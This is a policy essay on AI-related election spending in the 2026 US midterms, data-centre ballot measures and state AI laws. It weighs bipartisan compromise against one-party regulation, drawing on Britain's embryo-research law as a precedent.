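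Federal filings up to 6 November show that AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from groups on the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that wanted more regulation. Other totals differ because they count different groups. Molly White, who tracks technology money in politics, counted $79 million across 68 seats, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The $250 million figure in White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, includes spending by cryptocurrency companies.

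Reports of Anthropic's donations are a less reliable guide to election spending. In Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had given nothing since its first $20 million. Gage puts Anthropic's total at $40 million. Both can be right, because Reuters reported another $20 million gift in July. The money went to a nonprofit linked to Public First's super PACs, and Anthropic said the nonprofit could not spend it on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

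It is not obvious which side started the contest. Leading the Future was the first of these networks to bring large sums into elections, in August 2025, and Public First followed months later to oppose it. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. He doubted that the contest would have happened without that support. But supporting a bill is lobbying, and Anthropic's opponents could have responded with more lobbying. Leading the Future's early spending also brought in new donors on the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor who gave to both parties, told Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, that he began giving because he feared that industry money would silence candidates.

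### Alex Bores and the New York primary

The most expensive fight was inside the Democratic Party. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, had sponsored the RAISE Act, which makes developers of the most advanced models publish safety plans and report serious incidents. When he ran for a safe Manhattan seat in Congress, Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and groups that favoured regulation spent more than that supporting him. Sledge found $21.3 million of spending in the two networks' filings, while Rogelberg put total AI-related spending on the race at $27 million.

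Bores lost on 23 June to another assembly member, Micah Lasher, who had been the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, New York's former mayor. The industry gained little from Bores's defeat, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, promised to pursue the same AI rules, and said on election night that he would take no cues from either company. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported that the heavy advertising seemed mainly to have made Bores better known.

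The industry may have wanted to frighten other politicians more than to stop Bores. Kovacevich thinks one network was warning politicians who push for regulation and the other was promising to protect them. Such a warning works only if candidates believe that supporting AI laws will lose them votes, and by autumn many Democrats believed the opposite. *The AI Election* (2026), a report by the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, counted 136 races in which Democrats ran advertisements on holding those companies to account, at an estimated cost of $60 million. It found only two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024.

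That is the strongest sign so far that Democrats are trying to claim the issue as their own. Most of these advertisements linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, though some warned about AI's dangers. Candidates usually test such messages on voters before paying to broadcast them, so these candidates were probably responding more to public anger than to AI safety groups.

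### What the November results can show

The main candidate the industry backed in a competitive race was Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Leading the Future spent at least $3.2 million to support her, but she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The network ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Brockman had also withdrawn a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted.

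Public First's attempt to build support in both parties mostly failed on the Republican side. The winning Democrats it backed included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's main AI safety bills. The only Republican it backed who won was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, whom Democrats had attacked over tax breaks for Meta. In one Florida race, unusually, industry money was behind the winning Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and safety money was behind the losing Republican, Scott Singer.

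Working with Republicans also affected what Public First had to endorse. Its first advertisement, described in Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026), supported two of Blackburn's bills. One would protect children online. The other aimed to put into law the national framework Trump had called for in his order against state AI laws, which were then the strictest rules in the country.

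The two groups attacking industry money seem to have done best. All ten candidates they opposed lost, nine of them Republicans. Supporters count 11 defeats because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and took control of the Senate, so most of those Republicans might have lost anyway. If each had an 80 per cent chance of losing without any AI advertising, all nine would lose about 13 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, all nine would lose 39 per cent of the time. The true odds are higher, because a national swing affects every candidate at once. The same swing explains why the Democrats Public First backed won and the Republicans it backed lost.

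The tenth target is harder to explain this way. Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, lost his seat in a very good year for his party. Leading the Future had endorsed him, and Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Midterms, The OpenAI Serial Liar Problem* describes a letter from 14 organisations urging him and four other Democrats to reject the endorsement. His defeat is some evidence that industry money can hurt a candidate, but it was one race, and members of Congress lose for many reasons.

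Win rates are misleading for the industry's candidates too. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries and one had lost, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. But the network, like the cryptocurrency groups before it, put much of its money into seats its candidates were almost certain to win. Sledge calculated a few days before the election that only 5 per cent of AI groups' spending had gone to contested general election races.

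Many voters wouldn't have known that AI was involved. Fortune (2026) reported that in the Illinois primaries, advertisements that the AI and cryptocurrency industries paid for only occasionally mentioned those industries and mostly promised to fight Trump. If a candidate supported by these advertisements wins, we can't infer whether voters like the candidate's position on AI.

The election may still have made AI more partisan by removing Republicans who were open to regulation. Mike Rogers, whom Amodei's warning had persuaded, lost his Senate race in Michigan. A group on the industry's side had given him about $1 million in support, another example of how poorly donations matched candidates' views. Climate campaigners lost Republican allies in a similar way, and both losses had more to do with national elections than with anything advocates did.

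### Exit polls and data centres

In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. About 90 per cent said the same of government corruption and of the cost of living, and 74 per cent said it of the war in Iran. In AP's poll, only about a quarter of voters called AI data centres crucial.

Voters' answers about whether data centres influenced them depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) describes an experiment in an OpenAI-funded survey of 1,952 registered voters. Half were asked how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 per cent said "a lot" or "some". The other half were first asked whether those positions had influenced them at all, and 33 per cent reported any influence. Only 3 per cent of the whole sample called data centres the most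 important issue. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but voters were randomly assigned to the two halves, which makes the gap between them hard to dismiss. Even the Center for AI Safety, which favours regulation, says in a newsletter that it is unclear how strongly AI affected the results (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*).

Local votes show more clearly what people wanted. On 3 November voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centres, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, by Lundry's count. Earlier tallies gave 40 of 41. The one loss was in Harwood, North Dakota, where the measure covered reviews and hearings for large industrial projects and did not mention data centres. The restrictive side took 73 per cent of about 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 per cent voted to overturn the council's decision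 to rezone land for data centres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that 87 per cent of Democrats and 62 per cent of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community, but most of those Republicans still voted for Republican candidates. Voters can disagree with their party about a building near their homes without changing how they vote for Congress. A local ballot measure lets them act on that disagreement without supporting a Democrat.

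Democrats nevertheless gained from the issue. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that they won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia with tough positions on data centres. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown beat Husted after calling him "the face of data centers". The committee that runs Republican Senate campaigns had reportedly warned in August that data centres were hurting Husted. At least some Republican strategists therefore worried about losing votes, although party-cue theory suggests that Republicans would rally behind whatever Democrats attack.

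Data centres are a poor stand-in for AI safety, however. In the survey that OpenAI paid for, 23 per cent said their main worry about data centres was higher electricity bills, while 15 per cent said it was harms from AI. A limit on data centres might slow AI development, but it would not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities.

### Which laws passed

Congress has passed no general law on the safety of advanced AI. Its main AI law of the period is the Take It Down Act on intimate images, which hardly anyone in the House opposed. In October, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar's testing bill still seemed far from agreement, according to Hashim and Irwin. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act had not passed either. In *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, Nix (2026) likewise found little agreement among lawmakers on what to do, despite growing pressure to act.

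The states did more. California, where Democrats hold large majorities, passed a law in September 2025 that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, so Republicans in both chambers must have supported it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. She first obtained changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. Technology companies had lobbied against the stricter version, and they weakened it even though Democrats control the state and the vote had hardly divided the parties.

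Republican states also acted. Texas passed a milder law in June 2025 that bans some deliberate misuses of AI, such as systems meant to encourage self-harm. All three legislatures acted before the super PACs had spent much, so these laws can't be credited to election spending. The earlier campaign against the federal moratorium helped protect them, because the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing many such rules.

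### After the election

Democrats' victory has changed the Senate vote count more than any campaign about AI could have. From January, a bill that every Democrat and allied independent supports will need four Republican votes instead of 13 to overcome a filibuster, though Trump can still veto it. Guardrails Alliance's director wants Democrats to step "boldly" into the gap between Republican leaders and public opinion. Leading the Future replied before the election that any AI law would need 60 Senate votes and therefore a broad coalition. This argument served its interests, but it is still correct.

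Democrats do not agree on what to do with their majorities. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) note in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that many different kinds of Democrats won, with little consensus on AI. They expect the pressure to produce results by 2028 to divide the party. Casar has said that the next Congress should make it a priority to ban AI systems that build better ones, a narrower measure than the ban on superintelligence. In early December, Sanders again called for a pause and for the full ban.

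Leading the Future says it is committed to several elections and will be judged on 2028, while Guardrails Alliance still aims to make AI money "politically toxic". Republicans had begun to adjust before the vote. Guthrie had supported a kill switch, and in October the White House announced a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

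## Is early agreement between the parties worth preserving?

A few AI bills in Congress, including Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, still have sponsors from both parties. Advocates can accept compromises to get such bills passed, or hold out for stricter rules that may only ever have one party's support.

One reason to compromise early is that opposition to a rule tends to harden over time. While a technology is new, no party has promised to repeal the rules on it, and few companies have built a business that depends on being unregulated. Legislators who have voted for a rule may also find it awkward to attack it later, even if they backed it only to avoid a stricter one.

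### Passing laws while few people are watching

In 2021 Slow Boring, a newsletter about American politics, argued that Congress passes many bipartisan laws because the public pays no attention to them. It called this lawmaking "Secret Congress". Its examples from Barack Obama's last two years as president include a rewrite of federal schools policy, $305 billion for transport and a ban on plastic microbeads in cosmetics. Under Donald Trump, Congress put $35 billion into clean energy research and restricted hydrofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that the Kigali Amendment covers. Hardly anyone called this a climate bill, though the parties were deeply divided over climate change by then.

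The explanation builds on Frances Lee's research on presidents. An obscure bill brings the president little credit, so the other party has less reason to block it, and members of Congress are unlikely to lose a primary for supporting it. Slow Boring therefore advises advocates to find a few interested members in each party, brief their staff and help with the drafting. It notes that many campaign groups do the opposite because they want their funders to see them being active. *The Best-Kept Secret in Washington* (Kosar and Guida, 2026) used the same idea to defend Congress against its poor reputation.

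A list of laws that passed with little attention doesn't show that the lack of attention helped. A bill may get little attention because nobody objects to it, and a ban on plastic beads in face scrubs would probably have passed with heavy press coverage too. Sarah Binder found no sign in her count of congressional deadlock that attention makes failure more likely. The refrigerant law is better evidence, because its subject already divided the parties, but it may have passed because American manufacturers wanted it.

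Obscurity can also make a law easier to undo. The 2020 law against money laundering, another of Slow Boring's examples, required many small companies to tell the Treasury who really owned them. In March 2025 Trump's Treasury exempted American companies, leaving the requirement only for foreign ones. Few voters had heard of the rule, so the government risked little by doing this.

Opponents of regulation can also pursue their aims without public attention. The House passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules as part of a budget bill, and the ban failed only after people noticed it.

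### Who wins quiet fights

In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2012) argues that quiet bargaining usually favours business. He studied company takeover rules in Europe and Japan and found that the more the public cares about an issue, the less influence managers have over the rules. Governments often leave technical questions to committees of experts, many of whom work for companies or owe their appointment to them. Voters who aren't following the subject can't punish a politician for giving way to business.

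*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes how public attention to an issue can weaken the influence of business. After the 2008 financial crisis, once it became clear that David Cameron's government would impose strict reforms on large British banks, the banks stopped defending their common interests and each worried about its own position. Swiss business groups lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay. Business can still win when an issue is prominent, as when Swiss business groups helped to defeat an inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small firms. Bargaining out of public view has also benefited groups other than business, including Denmark's powerful trade unions.

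American evidence is similar. The political scientist Mark Smith examined well over 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. American Affairs reports that the Chamber tended to lose unless the public agreed with it, because issues that unite business often attract wide attention, which gives politicians an electoral reason to resist.

AI companies would have a large advantage in quiet negotiations over how to test advanced models, since few outsiders know the models well. Their lobbying helped weaken New York's RAISE Act even after the legislature had passed it. However, the companies would not all want the same rules, since Anthropic has supported some that others oppose.

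Schattschneider's 1957 lecture to American political scientists, *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, explained that the losing side in a fight has a reason to involve more people, and the winning side has a reason to keep them out, because a newcomer changes the balance between them. AI safety groups gained from this kind of wider involvement when a much broader coalition opposed the ban on state AI rules.

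In the same lecture, Schattschneider warned that big conflicts absorb small ones. He thought a cause had more to fear from a bigger, unrelated quarrel than from its direct opponents. If advocates make the argument about testing AI models louder, it could become part of the contest between Democrats and Republicans, with newcomers picking sides for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Widening the fight helps advocates only if most of the people who join it take their side.

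### What a party does for a cause it owns

Open conflict can also give a cause a party that works for it, while an idea that both parties mildly like is easier to ignore. Some effective altruists argued for the benefits of having such a party when discussing Andrew Yang, who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020 and warned about automation. They argued that the party can help even without a majority, through small changes inside government agencies, and that its supporters can keep working through charities, as they have on abortion and the environment.

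The political scientist Patrick Egan found some support for this in *Partisan Priorities* (2013). American parties spend more money and pass more laws on issues they own. But they don't get better results on those issues, and they give less weight to what most voters want. If Democrats came to own AI, they might pass more AI rules without passing better ones.

Daniel Eth, who writes about AI policy, made a related argument about elections in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*. When the AI industry and its critics both spend heavily, AI gets more attention, more people base their votes on it, and politicians have more reason to follow voters than donors. Most voters want AI regulated, so Eth expected the attention to help the side that wants regulation, even if the industry outspent its critics.

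This works only if Republican voters still want regulation once they know their leaders oppose strict rules. The 2026 elections didn't show whether they do, because the results for Public First's candidates largely followed the national swing to the Democrats.

### A worked comparison

A rough way to compare the two routes is to multiply a rule's chance of passing by its strength (from 0 to 100) and by the number of years it stays in force. The figures in this example are invented.

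| | Soft rule that both parties accept | Hard rule that one party passes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Strength | 20 | 70 |
| Years in force | 10 | 4 |
| Value over the rule's whole life | 0.6 × 20 × 10 = 120 | 0.25 × 70 × 4 = 70 |
| Value over the next three years | 0.6 × 20 × 3 = 36 | 0.25 × 70 × 3 = 52.5 |

The soft rule is worth more over its whole life, but the hard rule is worth more over the next three years. If both rules took effect today, the soft one would overtake the hard one after about five years and ten months. Someone who expects AI to become catastrophically dangerous before then should prefer the hard rule. The hard rule would also be worth more over the longer period if its chance of passing rose above about 43 per cent, which might happen if one party won the presidency and 60 Senate seats.

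The score also depends on what a rule replaces. An agreed federal law may override stricter state laws, as the 2016 law on labelling genetically modified food did. Suppose state AI laws already provide protection worth 15. A federal rule worth 20 that replaced them would add only 5, and its score would fall to 0.6 × 5 × 10 = 30. The hard rule would still score 55 after the same deduction.

A more basic objection is that a weak rule may achieve nothing. Multiplying by strength assumes that a rule with a strength of 20 prevents two-sevenths as much harm as one with a strength of 70. That may be reasonable for discrimination in hiring, where every employer who changes its software helps somebody. It may be wrong for a model that could escape human control, if a company can publish a safety plan, report an incident and still lose control of the model. If a rule needs a strength of at least 50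 to prevent the disaster, the weak rule scores zero however long it lasts.

A soft rule could still matter by making a stricter one more or less likely. Incident reports might give legislators evidence that they need stricter rules, or legislators might cite the law as proof that they have already dealt with the problem.

### How Britain agreed on embryo research

Britain's rules on embryo research are a good example of a lasting agreement on a divisive technology. In 1978 a British woman gave birth to the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. The technique also let scientists study human embryos in the laboratory. In 1982 the government asked a committee of 16 people, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend rules. *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews and Gallego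 Marquez, 2019) describes the committee as a mixture of doctors, scientists, lawyers, social workers and others, including a theologian. None of the doctors and scientists worked directly on IVF.

Warnock asked how the law should treat embryos, and the committee did not try to settle when life begins. She saw no point in recommending something Parliament would never pass. In July 1984 the committee proposed allowing research only under licence and only for 14 days after fertilisation. Anyone who kept an embryo for research beyond that would commit a crime.

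Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, traces the 14-day limit on embryo research to a November 1983 meeting, where the Warnock committee chose to base it on the primitive streak, an early sign of an embryo's organisation. Anne McLaren, a biologist on the committee, argued that the streak appears before any nervous system, so the embryo could not feel pain. She also argued that it appears at about the last point when an embryo can split into twins. Warnock later admitted that the committee could have chosen a slightly different number of days.

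Seven of the committee's 16 members disagreed with part of the proposal. Three opposed all research on embryos, and four opposed creating embryos for research. Warnock thought a unanimous committee would not have represented a divided public.

Parliament was at first hostile to embryo research. Theodosiou and Johnson (2011), in *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, report that most of the peers and MPs who spoke about it in autumn 1984 opposed it. In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill by Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist, that would have banned it, but the bill ran out of parliamentary time. By contrast, early agreement about commercial surrogacy allowed Parliament to pass a law against it quickly in 1985, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament's debates.

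Scientists used the delay to regulate themselves. In 1985 the professional body for obstetricians and the Medical Research Council, a public research funder, set up a voluntary licensing authority that applied the 14-day limit. By 1990 the government knew of no embryo research in Britain that the authority had not approved.

Researchers also campaigned in public, writing to newspapers, lobbying MPs and helping to found Progress, a campaign group that won support from disability charities. The researchers stressed that their work could help couples avoid passing on genetic diseases. In an April 1985 poll, support for embryo research rose from 32 to 51 per cent when people were asked to consider this benefit. The argument also split the opposition, because Powell approved of testing embryos for disease and some of his allies did not. Five days before the decisive vote in 1990, doctors in London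 announced the first pregnancy after such a test.

Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government gave MPs a free vote. It drafted one clause permitting research and an alternative forbidding it, and its ministers presented the case for each. On 23 April 1990 MPs rejected a ban by 364 to 193 and then approved licensed research by 362 to 189. Hansard (1990) lists Thatcher, Labour's Neil Kinnock and the Liberal Democrats' Paddy Ashdown on the winning side, along with the next three prime ministers. The losing side was just as mixed and included the Conservative Norman Tebbit and Labour's George Galloway.

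Compared with 1985, votes for a ban fell by 45, while votes against it rose by almost 300. Only 304 MPs had voted on Powell's bill in 1985, so much of the change probably came from MPs who had stayed away then or entered Parliament at the 1987 election. The scientists won by involving more people, as Schattschneider would have advised, but the people they brought in did not split along party lines.

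### What made the agreement possible

In an interview that BioEdge quotes, Warnock said the 14-day rule, which set a clear limit, was the only reason the proposals got through Parliament. *The embryo as moral work object* instead argues that the new regulator was crucial, because it made scientists accountable to the public. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* defends such compromises more generally, arguing that research depends on public trust, which a law would damage if it simply imposed one side's view of embryos on the other.

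Scientists also gave up almost nothing under the limit, because nobody managed to grow a human embryo to 14 days in the laboratory until 2016, 26 years after the limit became law. This is a strong argument for setting limits early. Forbidding a kind of AI system is easier before any company has built one, because no company has to give up a product or write off an investment.

Parliament expanded the permitted research in 2001 and updated the law in 2008. Warnock (2008), in *A victory for all humanity*, celebrated the Commons' decision to pass the later bill without amendments. The 14-day limit on embryo research remains in force, but it now prevents research that scientists have the ability to do. The regulator has recommended allowing some research up to 28 days (Progress Educational Trust, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). The Nuffield Council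 on Bioethics, an independent British body, is reviewing the rule, and PoliticsHome has published a warning that the old law could hold back innovation. AI rules would probably become outdated much faster, so a lasting agreement on the wrong limit could be worse than one that Congress has to renegotiate.

An American AI bill would lack some of the British law's advantages. British parties usually let MPs vote freely on abortion, so a related issue was less likely to split them. Some MPs still feared that abortion would dominate the debate, and about 40 signed a House of Commons motion, *Human Fertilisation And Embryology* (1990), asking colleagues to keep it out of the bill. The final Act lowered the time limit for most abortions, but MPs voted on that as a separate question. In the United States, the abortion dispute stopped Congress from banning even the kind of cloning that almost everyone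 opposed.

Britain's scientists also wanted regulation, because they feared a ban. Powell's bill had won its first vote by a wide margin, which made strict licensing look attractive by comparison. American AI companies have less reason to compromise. Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence has come nowhere near passing, and without a new federal law, many companies would probably face no federal AI law at all.

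### Keeping both parties involved

Some AI safety advocates recommend endorsing a bill only if it has sponsors from both parties. They think the push for Joe Biden's executive order on AI was a mistake, because an executive order comes from one president and this one gave Republicans something to repeal. Requiring sponsors from both parties is a simple rule to follow, but it lets either party veto what advocates ask for.

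Choosing the right messengers may help persuade voters. Republicans doubt climate science less when they hear Republican leaders accept it, and there is some evidence that conservative messengers can be persuasive outside a laboratory. *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change Through Targeted Advertising* (2021), by Matthew Goldberg and colleagues, tested a month of online video advertising in two competitive congressional districts, with speakers and arguments chosen to appeal to Republicans. Republicans' acceptance that climate change is happening, caused by humans and harmful rose by several percentage points. The study didn't show whether this change made them want stricter laws or survived later attacks by Republican politicians.

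Public First has tried to bring both parties together by choosing one former Democratic and one former Republican member of Congress as its leaders. Most of the Republicans it backed still lost in November.

Another method is to warn people about claims that cast doubt on a scientific consensus before they hear them. Toby Bolsen and James Druckman tested this in *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (2015), using national survey experiments in the United States on carbon nanotubes (tiny tubes of carbon) and fracking (a way of extracting oil and gas). They defined "politicisation" narrowly, as exploiting the uncertainty in all science to cast doubt on a consensus. Politicised claims weakened the effect of telling people about the consensus. Warning people in advance to dismiss the claims counteracted this, and corrections afterwards could also help.

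Advocates could use similar warnings when opponents misrepresent test results for AI models. The warnings would be harder to justify in disputes about extinction, because experts do disagree about how likely it is. Bolsen and Druckman tested attacks on scientific evidence, so their results don't show whether a warning would stop Republicans from following Trump.

ControlAI's success with British parliamentarians suggests that a small group can win support from several parties by approaching politicians directly. Its team of three won over Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, among others. But signing a statement is much easier for a politician than voting for a law that companies oppose, and Britain still has no general AI law. Cross-party support may be easy to keep while politicians only have to sign a statement.

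### Will the parties divide anyway?

Some people in AI safety expect the American parties to divide over AI by about 2028, no matter which of these methods advocates choose. Primaries reward candidates who fight the other side, and there is no third party for voters who agree with one party on AI and the other on everything else. On this view, advocates should delay public attention to AI for as long as they can.

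Advocates have limited power to keep AI out of public attention, and more voters already see it as a priority. But a subject can be prominent while parts of it stay obscure. According to Slow Boring, while the parties argued publicly over Biden's infrastructure plan in 2021, a Senate committee unanimously approved a transport bill that hardly anyone noticed. Similarly, voters who are angry about data centres may never hear of a clause in the annual defence bill that funds the testing of AI models.

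Prominent issues don't always divide Congress. In March 2024 the House voted 352 to 65 to make TikTok's Chinese owner sell the video app or face a ban in the United States. About 170 million Americans used TikTok, and President Biden supported the bill, which would impose a strict rule on a large technology company. Its sponsors had worked on the text privately, then took it from introduction to a House vote in eight days. It became law that April. Fear of China united the parties on TikTok, but on AI it is a common argument against strict rules. Despite this agreement, Trump repeatedly postponed enforcing the law after he returned to office.

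Even if agreement on AI is bound to end, rules passed before then could remain useful for years. British MPs passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 with almost no votes against it, and Conservative prime ministers later governed under it for 14 years. The party did not promise to repeal it until October 2025. By then Britain's greenhouse gas emissions were about half their 1990 level, although the country had begun moving away from coal long before the Act.
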